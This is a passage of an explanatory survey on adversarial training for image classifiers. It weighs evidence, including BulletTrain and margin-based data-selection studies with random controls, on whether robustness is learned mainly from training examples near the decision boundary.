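# Whether robustness is learned mainly from training examples near the decision boundary

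## Adversarial training and what the hypothesis claims

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier more resistant to deliberate tampering with its inputs. A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry" for a photograph. In ordinary training, it learns from unaltered labelled examples. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm first alters those examples, within a fixed limit, to make the current model misclassify them, and the model then learns from the altered versions with their original labels. Small malicious changes fool the resulting network less often, but training takes several times as much computation and usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

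One hypothesis is that most of the benefit of adversarial training comes from a small number of sensitive training examples close to the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. If that is right, attacking all the other examples during training is largely unnecessary, and adversarial training could take much less computation. BulletTrain, a training method that searches the dataset for such examples, is based on this idea. The two main competing views are that the hardest examples do harm and that robustness comes from varied examples across the whole dataset.

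### The min-max objective and its cost

Ordinary networks are extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attack has altered but that look the same to a person. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a one-step attack cut a small network's accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 99.2% to 6.4%. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a 20-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.01% to zero on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs in ten classes used in most work on this question. The perturbation budget, ε, caps how much an attack may change an image. For CIFAR-10 it is usually 8/255, which means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

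Mądry and colleagues wrote the training problem as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input with label y, drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, θ are the network's parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation is δ, and the condition under the "max" keeps its largest entry within the budget. The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization trains the model on the results. If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no permitted perturbation fools the model on that input, so the formula describes a goal as well as a training method. It remains the usual starting point. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, trains its robust models on the same objective.

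Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from the input, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient shows which direction raises the loss for each pixel value. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the full step α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. To check the approximation, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around sample images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better.

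A single attack step would take less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that, with a large perturbation budget, networks trained against one-step attacks overfit to them and had no resistance to PGD. So the extra steps seem to matter, and they account for most of the computation. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the whole network, as does an ordinary parameter update. With K attack steps before every update, the total is K+1 pairs of passes, or eleven times the ordinary amount for ten-step PGD (PGD-10). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this as a minimum, since adversarial training may also need more passes over the data, while *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds the factor to K. Shafahi and colleagues measured 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step adversarial training, a ratio of about 6.9.

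By the same count, if only a share p of the examples needs a K-step attack, each update takes about 1 + pK times the computation of an ordinary one. Attacking a fifth of the examples with ten steps, rather than all of them, reduces this multiple from 11 to 3. The saving depends on identifying the right fifth without attacking every example first. Shafahi and colleagues saved computation without selecting examples, by reusing each backward pass to update both the image and the parameters. Their model reached 46.82% accuracy under a 20-step attack after 785 minutes of training, against 45.84% for the seven-step model.

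### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. An attack may fail because the model is robust or only because the attack is weak, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

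The second case was common. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model fell only three points, to 44.04%.

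PGD can overstate robustness when a network's raw class scores, its logits, grow so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, and the model looks robust. Any method that changes how training treats particular examples might also change the scale of the logits, so a gain that appears only under PGD is suspect. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack partly for this reason. It covered more than 120 models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

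### Robust and non-robust features

What does a network learn in adversarial training that it doesn't learn otherwise? The most influential answer comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take the case of two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label:

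$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the permitted set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. A faint texture might be such a feature, whereas the shape of an ear might be robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since both lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues showed how useful non-robust features are by giving images random new labels and adding small perturbations that made an ordinary network predict those labels. The resulting training set makes no sense to a person, but a network trained on it classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

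Both definitions average over the whole data distribution, so a robust feature is a pattern across many inputs, and no single training image contains one. The hypothesis about boundary examples must therefore be about which images, once attacked, lead the network to learn such patterns.

### The margin and its stand-ins

Testing the hypothesis requires a measure of how close an input is to the decision boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the boundary as the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. An input's margin is the length of the smallest perturbation that reaches this set. Computing the margin exactly is intractable, so they estimate it with DeepFool, an attack that replaces the network with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats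 until the label changes. The distance travelled is an upper bound on the true margin.

In their experiments, margins shrank during ordinary training and stayed much larger under adversarial training. Images that the network misclassified were closer to the boundary, on average, than those it classified correctly. This is a reason to distinguish boundary examples from hard examples, since both can be close to the boundary but on opposite sides of it. A boundary example here is one that the model classifies correctly when unaltered but wrongly after some perturbation within a stated distance. A hard example is one that the model gets wrong, or is unsure of, through much of training.

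Running DeepFool on every image at every update would take more computation than it saved, so most methods use a faster measure. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, and takes one forward pass. It depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying them all by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any decision. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same subtraction to the model's probabilities, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Prediction entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. It ignores the label, so it doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers.

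All of these describe the model's output, while the margin is a distance in the input. In DeepFool's step formula for a linear model with two classes, the distance to the boundary is the gap between the scores divided by the length of that gap's gradient. The stand-ins use the gap but leave out the gradient. An image with a large gap can still be easy to push over the boundary if the scores change steeply around it.

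Counting attack steps gives a measure closer to distance in input space. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT, 2020) defines the distance as the smallest number of PGD steps needed to cause a misclassification. The count is coarse, since it can take only a few values, and it depends on the attack's path. Wang, Liu and colleagues give an example in which plain PGD stalled at step 14 and still hadn't succeeded after 50 steps, so the image seemed very safe, but a PGD variant with momentum and an adjusted step size caused a misclassification at step 15. The count is also available only after the attack's computation is done.

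### Three claims that can come apart

GAIRAT is based on a direct statement of the hypothesis. It argues that networks have too little capacity to fit every attacked example, so training should favour those that help to fix the position of the boundary. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, similarly depends on the few points nearest its dividing line. GAIRAT's argument contains at least three claims.

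The sparsity claim is that only a few examples matter for robustness at any given moment in training. The persistence claim is that the same few matter throughout training. The proximity claim is that these examples can be identified by their closeness to the decision boundary.

Sparsity can hold without persistence because the boundary moves as the network learns. An example that shaped it in the fifth pass over the data may be irrelevant by the eightieth. GAIRAT describes a falling number of easily attacked training examples as the model becomes robust, which suggests such turnover. But Mickisch and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, most images misclassified in one pass had also been misclassified in the pass before, so turnover may be slow. Proximity can fail even when the other two hold. For instance, the few examples that matter might be typical members of rare subgroups,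 which need not lie near any boundary.

Whether boundary examples are few also depends on the distance chosen. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of test images correctly without an attack and 45.8% under attack. The model therefore gets 41.5% of the test set right until the images are perturbed within 8/255. By the definition above, all of these images are boundary examples at that distance, and they are too many to call few. The hypothesis is a substantive claim only with a much smaller distance limit or an additional way to rank examples.

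### Concentration, redundancy and the random control

In an invented example, full adversarial training gives 50% robust accuracy, and attacking only a chosen fifth of the training images gives 48%. This would not show that the choice of images mattered, because any fifth might have given a similar result. A network probably learns much the same features from different photographs of the same kind of object, so once it has learned from some attacked examples, it may gain little more from the rest.

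Concentration means that a few particular examples matter, while redundancy means that almost any few are enough. Both predict that the chosen fifth nearly matches the full set, so that result fits both. A control trained in exactly the same way on a randomly drawn fifth can distinguish them. If the random fifth also reaches 48%, the selection rule contributed nothing. If it reaches 35%, the choice of examples added 13 points. On the arithmetic alone, a mix of the two is most likely. The gap between random and full training would then show how far redundancy goes, and the gap between chosen and random would show the concentration.

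The control set should match the chosen set in size, class balance and how often it changes. The frequency matters because drawing a new random fifth of the images at every update eventually exposes every image to attack, whereas fixing a random fifth at the start limits the attacks to those images.

### Three interventions

Researchers test the hypothesis by treating some examples differently from others, and they do so in three ways that are easy to confuse. One formula covers them all:

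$$\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, L(\theta,\; x_i + m_i\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

Here δᵢ is the perturbation that the attack produces for example i. If mᵢ is zero, the model still trains on the original image and its label. If wᵢ is zero, the example is removed from training. Any other change to wᵢ affects how much the attacked example influences the parameters.

Leaving examples unperturbed is the cleanest test because it removes only the attack. It also saves most of the computing. Removing examples takes away their labels as well, so robust accuracy can fall because the model has become a worse classifier. In a simplified linear setting, *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that adding hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. Removing hard examples would avoid the loss of robust accuracy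 but give up the gain in clean accuracy, while leaving them unperturbed might avoid the loss and keep the gain. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) removes harder examples from training, on the view that they bend the boundary and leave the easy ones less robust. A network may also memorise a hard example without learning anything general from it.

Reweighting alone doesn't reduce computation if the method still attacks every example, as GAIRAT does. GAIRAT's weights average one, so raising some means lowering others, and a gain in robustness could come from giving more weight to examples near the decision boundary or less weight to those far from it.

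The claims then make these predictions, each against a random control:

| Claim | Leave the other examples unperturbed | Remove the other examples | Shift weight to the chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | A small set, chosen afresh at each update, keeps most of the robust accuracy | Skipping the others for that update costs little robustness, though clean accuracy may fall | Weights recomputed during training preserve or raise robust accuracy |
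| Persistence | A list fixed once works about as well as one chosen afresh | A fixed subset trains a model nearly as robust as the full set does | Frozen weights work about as well as recomputed ones |
| Proximity | Attacking small-margin examples beats attacking a random set | A small-margin subset beats a random subset | Extra weight on small-margin examples beats the same weights dealt out at random |

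*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a field split between methods that give boundary examples larger weights and methods that reduce their weights or perturbations. Only some of these methods contradict each other, because weight and perturbation size are separate interventions, and an example could deserve more weight and a smaller perturbation at once.

Their own experiment shows how much the comparison group matters. On CIFAR-10, they selected the images that an attack could still cause the model to misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget, and cut the training perturbations on those images to that tenth or to zero. This barely changed final robustness, while the same cut on the non-boundary images reduced it sharply. The result may count against the proximity claim, but the two groups may differ in size, and weakening the attack on a large group is a bigger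 intervention than weakening it on a small one. Redundancy between images would also produce this pattern. Applying the same cut to a random set as large as the boundary group would show whether the boundary images matter less than others or about as much.

### Why robust accuracy is indirect evidence

Even a well-controlled difference in robust accuracy concerns the model's answers, and the hypothesis is partly about what the model has learned. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier consists of a set of features, a weight for each, and a constant:

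$$C(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(b+\sum_{f\in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

Two training runs could learn the same features F and differ only in the weights or in b. Their robust accuracies would then differ, even though neither run had learned a robust feature that the other lacked. Two models with quite different features can also resist attack on the same share of test images.

Ilyas and colleagues devised a more direct test. They took an adversarially trained model and, for each training image, started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the model's last internal layer responded as it did to the training image. The new images carry mainly the features that the robust model uses. A new network given only ordinary training on these images achieved good robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary model as the source, the new network had almost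 no robust accuracy. Researchers could apply this procedure to one model trained with attacks on boundary examples and another trained with attacks on a random set, to test whether the first had learned features that the second had missed. The result would be approximate, because the method controls only the features that the source model uses and assumes that the adjustment leaves all others unchanged.

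## The case that boundary examples do most of the work

Support vector machines, one type of classifier, provably depend only on the training examples nearest the boundary. The proof does not extend to neural networks, where the case for the hypothesis rests on experiments. The most detailed are in *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). *BulletTrain* was partly inspired by a method for training support vector machines that keeps a working set of examples that violate the current margin, trains only on those, and then updates the set.

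### Where the claim is exact

A support vector machine separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a flat boundary, the set of points where w·x + b = 0. The vector w sets the boundary's orientation, and b sets its position. Training minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example xᵢ with label yᵢ. This gives the separating boundary farthest from its nearest training example.

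Suppose an attacker can move each example by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The most damaging move goes straight towards the boundary and lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖. If the constraint must hold even after that move, the problem becomes:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-\epsilon\|w\|\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i$$

To solve it, write s for the length of w, u for its direction and c for b/s. The distance from example i to the boundary is then dᵢ = yᵢ(u·xᵢ + c), which is negative on the wrong side, and the constraints reduce to one:

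$$s\,\big(\min_i d_i-\epsilon\big)\ge 1$$

Minimizing s means maximizing the smallest distance, which the ordinary machine already does. Let γ be the largest value that distance can take. If ε is less than γ, both problems have the same u and c, so the robust w is parallel to the ordinary one and the boundary stays in the same place. Only the length of w changes, from 1/γ without the attack to 1/(γ − ε) with it. If ε is γ or more, no flat boundary withstands the attack on every training example.

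The support vectors are the examples whose constraints hold with equality. Deleting any other example leaves the solution unchanged. To see why, suppose that a deletion allowed a better solution, with a shorter w, and take a very small step towards it from the old one. The remaining constraints still hold because the set of permitted solutions is convex. The deleted example's constraint also holds, because it held with strict inequality at the old solution and the step is small. But w is now shorter, so the old solution was not the best one, which is a contradiction.

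In a one-dimensional example, the points −3 and −1 belong to class −1, and 2 and 5 belong to class +1. Without an attack, the two inner points require w − b ≥ 1 and 2w + b ≥ 1. Adding these gives 3w ≥ 2, so the smallest w is 2/3, with b = −1/3 and the boundary at 0.5. With an attack of size ε = 0.5, the constraints become 0.5w − b ≥ 1 and 1.5w + b ≥ 1, which give w = 1 and b = −0.5 and leave the boundary at 0.5. The left-hand sides of the constraints for the outer points, −3 and 5, are then 3 and 4, above the required 1, so deleting both points has no effect. Deleting −1 would move the boundary to −0.5.

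In this example, two of the four points determine the boundary (sparsity), they are the same two for every ε below 1.5 (persistence), and they are the nearest to it (proximity). The attack changes nothing, however, because ordinary training had already put the boundary at 0.5. The proof identifies the examples that determine the boundary, but it gives no reason to think that attacking them makes a model robust.

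For images, the usual budget limits each pixel value separately. The term ε‖w‖ then becomes ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w, and the attack can tilt the boundary. Deleting an example that is not a support vector still does not change the solution, because the set of permitted solutions is still convex.

Real classes usually overlap, and the machine then pays a penalty for each violation instead of forbidding it. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this version, too, is equivalent to training against an attacker. Up to the sign convention for b, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes the equivalence as follows:

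$$\min_{w,b}\ \lambda\|w\|+\sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+\;=\;\min_{w,b}\ \max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^*\le\lambda}\ \sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big]_+$$

The bracket with the plus sign is zero whenever its content is negative, so an example well on the correct side adds no loss. The star marks the dual norm, which for the Euclidean norm is the Euclidean norm itself. On the right-hand side, the attacker divides one total budget λ among all the examples, whereas in adversarial training each example has its own budget. Moving an example that already has some loss raises the total loss at the full rate. Moving an example well on the correct side adds no loss until it reaches the margin, so the attacker has no reason to use any budget on it. But attacking examples on the wrong side of the boundary raises the loss as much as attacking those just inside the margin, so the equivalence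 doesn't support BulletTrain's choice to ignore examples on the wrong side.

### Why the proof stops at networks

A support vector machine works with fixed features, either the raw inputs or a transformation chosen in advance, and training adjusts only w and b. A network also learns its features, so removing an example far from the boundary could change those features and therefore which examples are near the boundary.

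Adversarial training changes a network's features a great deal. *The Easy Path to Robustness* examined the last internal layer of ResNet-18, a common image network. This layer describes each image with 512 numbers. Twelve principal components (independent directions of variation) accounted for 95% of the variance in those numbers after ordinary training, compared with 143 after adversarial training. A proof that holds the features constant cannot show which examples caused this change.

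Networks also use a different loss, usually cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero. With two classes, an example with logit margin m influences the update in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is about 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. About 40 examples at a margin of 5 therefore have as much influence as one at a margin of 1, and a large dataset may well contain the easier examples in that ratio.

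### BulletTrain's three groups

Hua and colleagues sort training examples by how the current model classifies them. Outliers are examples the model misclassifies even when unaltered. Boundary examples are those it classifies correctly until the attack alters them. Robust examples are those it classifies correctly before and after the attack.

They argue that an outlier is already too hard, so there is no need to make it harder. A robust example has a margin larger than the perturbation budget, so training on an attacked copy adds little. Li and Spratling (2025) found some support for the argument about robust examples. After adversarial training, many of the least vulnerable training examples stayed correctly classified even at about 30 times the budget. At the usual 8/255, that would be 240/255, nearly the whole range of a pixel value. Li and Spratling measured this along the adversarial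 direction, so the boundary could be closer in some other direction.

Examples can change groups as the boundary moves, so BulletTrain regroups the examples in every batch. The method depends on the sparsity and proximity claims but not on the persistence claim.

Hua and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST with a four-layer network, ten passes over the data and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They sorted the images in each batch into three groups using a ten-step PGD attack, which groups them accurately but takes more computation than it could save. They then gave one group no attack steps and varied the number from zero to seven for the other two. Finally, they tested the trained networks against a 100-step PGD attack with 20 restarts.

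Robust accuracy was 90.6% with seven steps for every image. No setting reached 40% when boundary examples were left unperturbed. The best setting reached 89.2% when robust examples were left unperturbed, and about 1 point above the baseline when outliers were. That gain may be partly luck, since it is the difference between the best of many settings and a single baseline.

### How much follows from the definition

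The drop below 40% may come mostly from how Hua and colleagues define boundary examples, so it may be weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks. These are the examples on which the attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If they are left unperturbed, the only remaining attacks are those that fail and those on images the model already gets wrong. Robust accuracy would probably collapse under this rule even if nearness to the boundary didn't matter in itself.

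The affected group probably isn't small, either. Its size depends on the model, although Hua and colleagues found that boundary examples were the smallest of their three groups. Mądry and colleagues found that a one-step attack fools an ordinary MNIST network on nearly every image. Nearly every image that such a network classifies correctly is therefore a boundary example. A network that never trains on successful attacks should remain almost as easy to fool. The rule would then withhold attacks from most of the dataset, and the result would mainly show that adversarial training needs attacks.

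Hua and colleagues ran no random control. A suitable one would be a second run that leaves as many images unperturbed in each batch as the rule did, but chooses them at random. If robust accuracy also fell below 40%, the smaller number of attacks would explain the drop. If it stayed near 90%, the choice of images would matter, but the reason could still be that attacks on those images succeed, regardless of their distance from the boundary. Testing whether distance itself matters would require comparing, within the boundary group, images that a tiny perturbation pushes across the boundary with images that need almost the full perturbation budget.

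The 89.2% result is more informative because it suggests that, on MNIST, failed attacks contribute only about 1.4 points of robust accuracy. This supports the sparsity claim, as long as a method can predict which attacks will fail.

### Sorting examples without attacking them

In practice, BulletTrain has to sort the images before attacking them. It finds the outliers from the model's predictions on the unaltered images, which training computes anyway. It separates boundary from robust examples using the variance of the model's class probabilities. With ten classes, this variance is 0.09 when one class has all the probability, 0.04 when two classes share it equally, and zero when all ten are equal. A low variance means the model is unsure, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that the image is near the boundary. Cross-entropy loss and gradient size worked about as well in their tests.

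BulletTrain also has to decide how many images to treat as robust. It keeps a running estimate F of their share and updates it after each batch:

$$F\leftarrow p\,F+(1-p)\,\gamma\,a$$

Here a is the share of the batch that the model classified correctly after BulletTrain's own perturbations, and p determines how slowly the estimate changes. The factor γ (here a constant, not a distance) makes the estimate conservative and was 0.8 in the main experiments. The images in the top share F by variance count as robust, and the remaining correctly classified images form the boundary group.

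This group differs from the one in the definition. If images sorted as robust receive no attack steps, they automatically count as correct after the attack, even if a real attack would have succeeded. In the CIFAR-10 run with no steps on robust examples, the reported F averaged 0.55, so a must have averaged about 0.55/0.8, or 0.69. The unattacked robust group supplied 0.55 of that. The other 0.14 must have come from the boundary group, which was 0.26 of the data, so roughly half of the supposed boundary examples withstood a ten-step attack and were robust by the definition.

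### BulletTrain on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments applied BulletTrain to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on an image and on its attacked copy. The baseline used ten attack steps for every image. BulletTrain used ten for boundary examples, none for outliers, and zero or two for robust examples. The main test used a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

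| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share in boundary group |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten steps for every image | 84.92% | 56.61% | – |
| BulletTrain, no steps on robust examples | 87.50% | 52.10% | 26% |
| BulletTrain, two steps on robust examples | 85.89% | 56.35% | 28% |

Attacking only the boundary group, about a quarter of the data, lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points. Adding two steps on the robust group recovered nearly all of the loss. Each of those steps was 0.85 times the budget, so two could move a pixel value to the limit. The successful version of BulletTrain therefore perturbed about 82% of the images, potentially by the full amount, and saved computation mainly by making the attacks less precise. This result is weaker than the claim that only a small fraction of examples matters. BulletTrain may still be a good way to save computation, since it trained about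 twice as fast as the baseline.

The loss from using no attack steps on robust examples was also larger than on MNIST, where it was 1.4 points. Robust examples may matter more on a harder dataset, or the sorting rule may make more mistakes than a ten-step attack does and leave some vulnerable images unattacked.

Precise attacks on the boundary group seem to add little. With three steps on boundary examples and two on robust ones, BulletTrain reached 55.93%, within half a point of the ten-step version. Hua and colleagues also tested a fast training method that gives every image the same number of steps, and with three steps it reached 53.52%. Boundary examples received three steps in both cases, so extra steps on them cannot explain the 2.4-point difference. Leaving the outliers unperturbed might explain it, but other differences between the two training procedures seem the more likely cause,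 because ordinary TRADES also attacks the outliers and reached 56.61%.

Hua and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but they tried longer PGD attacks. Under 100 steps with ten restarts, TRADES had 54.32% robust accuracy with BulletTrain and 54.33% without it. Under 1,000 steps with five restarts, the figures were 54.41% and 54.49%. The accuracies are therefore not similar just because PGD was stopped too early. However, PGD could still miss some weaknesses, such as those hidden by a vanishing gradient.

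BulletTrain also worked with MART, an adversarial training method that treats misclassified examples specially. Robust accuracy rose from 57.39% to 58.74%, even though the outliers, about 26% of the data, received no attack steps. Hua and colleagues also trained networks to withstand common image corruptions, such as blur, rather than attacks. Applying the method's extra loss term to only 35% of the CIFAR-10 images kept accuracy on corrupted images at 88.8%, compared with 86.9% without the term. Neither experiment included a randomly chosen group of the same size for comparison.

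### A quarter of each batch, chosen by margin or at random

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) did include a random control in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*. They attacked only a quarter of each batch and compared several ways of choosing that quarter. Their main method gives each image a weight of 1/(|m| + c), where m is the logit margin and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and then draws images at random in proportion to their weights. If four images had margins of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, the image with a margin of 0.1 would have about an 88% chance of being drawn first, and the one with a margin of 10 about 1%.

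The rule ignores the sign of the margin, so it also tends to select images that the model misclassifies by a small margin, which BulletTrain would leave unperturbed. Images are selected uniformly at random for the first two passes over the data, while margins are still unreliable. The training loss is the average loss on the attacked quarter plus a weighted average of the clean loss over the whole batch. Each selected image therefore has four times the influence it would have if the attacked loss were averaged over the full batch.

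On CIFAR-10, under a 40-step PGD attack, the margin rule reached 40.25% robust accuracy, compared with 30.23% for a random quarter and 38.02% for full adversarial training. Ye and colleagues also tested a rule that chooses images whose gradients point in the same direction as the batch average. It reached only 32.19%, so choosing images by some measure of importance was not enough to produce the gain. On MNIST, the margin rule reached 91.25%, a random quarter 88.98% and full training 91.14%.

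A 10-point gap between the margin rule and a random choice of the same size is the kind of evidence that would support the hypothesis, but the experiment has several weaknesses. Full adversarial training reached only 38.02%. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, the same type of network reached 46.27% under 20-step PGD, about 8 points higher, after TRADES training on a random 60% of the images. A selection rule may easily match or beat such a weak baseline.

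The model without adversarial training is more worrying, because it kept 11.55% accuracy under attack. Such a model should have almost none, as Shafahi and colleagues found. The attack probably failed on some images where it should have succeeded, perhaps because large logits had flattened the gradient. If it failed more often on some models than on others, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 10 points. AutoAttack would help settle this. Ye and colleagues list it as part of their evaluation, but their results tables contain only PGD-40 figures. They also don't report how much their results varied across repeated runs.

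The random control's clean accuracy was oddly low, at 71.28% compared with 78.73% for full adversarial training. The control trained on more unaltered images, which would normally raise clean accuracy. Something else may have lowered it, and the same cause could explain the run's low robust accuracy.

### A re-run with a different result

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues tested the margin rule independently in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They used a close variant of the same network, attacked 20% or 30% of each batch, and averaged three runs. Their model without adversarial training had 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the attack worked as it should on that model.

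| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ye and colleagues, 25% attacked | Asante and colleagues, 20% attacked | Asante and colleagues, 30% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.23% | 31.95% | 31.00% |
| Choice by margin | 40.25% | 31.92% | 31.46% |
| Full adversarial training | 38.02% | 36.09% | 36.09% |

The advantage of the margin rule disappeared. Random selection gave similar results in both studies, so they differ almost entirely in their results for the margin rule. Asante and colleagues also found no consistent pattern on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the margin rule beat random selection by 2.6 points with 20% attacked and by 4.6 with 30%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it did worse than random selection by 2.9 and 1.8 points. On MNIST, the differences were below 1 point and went in both directions.

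This re-run has its own problems. Full adversarial training was even weaker than in the original, and the only test was 50-step PGD. On all four datasets, attacking a random 20% of each batch also gave higher robust accuracy than attacking 30%, which is hard to explain if the models were properly trained. Still, the re-run makes the 10-point gap much weaker evidence for the proximity claim.

Asante and colleagues argue that the logit margin is a poor measure of vulnerability. They prove that an image can have any margin while the model's scores change arbitrarily fast around it. In their construction, the predicted class's score is A at the image and falls linearly by n per unit of distance, while a rival class's score stays at zero. The margin is A, but the boundary is only A/n away. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the image looks safe by its margin but is 0.01 from the boundary.

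Their alternative scores each image by applying ordinary changes, such as flipping, cropping or erasing a patch, and dividing the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. Attacking the 20% of images with the highest scores gave 38.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.5 points above random selection and 2.4 points above full adversarial training. If this result holds up, it supports the sparsity claim, but it is less clear what it shows about proximity to the boundary. The score measures how steeply the logits change, not the gap between the top two, so an image with a high score isn't necessarily near the boundary. The score also relies on changes such as flips, which move an image far outside the small neighbourhood that an attacker can reach.

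### Other recent tests

*The Easy Path to Robustness* tested the reverse of the hypothesis by keeping only the images whose loss had been least sensitive to pixel changes during ordinary training, which it found to be further from the boundary. TRADES training on 60% of CIFAR-10 chosen this way gave 48.01% robust accuracy, compared with 46.27% for a random 60%. The gap was larger with 5% of the images, at 28.41% compared with 23.83%. If images near the boundary were the most valuable to train on, removing them first should have done worse than removing images at random.

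Two differences between the experiments could explain their conflicting results. The easy images were selected using an ordinary model before adversarial training began, and an image far from that model's boundary may be close to a robust model's boundary. The test with easy images also removed all other images from training, whereas BulletTrain keeps every image. Easy images did not always do better, either. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the easy 40% reached 51.66%, compared with 52.76% for a random 40%.

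Recent methods build on the original idea. *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (2025) filters training images by a margin-based measure of vulnerability and reports higher clean and robust accuracy than other fast methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing those images, because the methods also differ in other ways. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, apply the idea to the extra unlabelled or synthetic images that some robust training uses, favouring those near the boundary. Selection there decides which images enter training at all, so a gain could come from the images themselves as well as from attacking them.

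## The case that the hardest examples do harm

Under the boundary hypothesis, most training images are unnecessary for robustness but not harmful. A competing view is that the hardest images lower robust accuracy, so a model should resist attacks better if training leaves them out or pushes the model less to fit them. The evidence starts from robust overfitting, a problem in adversarial training that ordinary training largely avoids.

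### Robust overfitting

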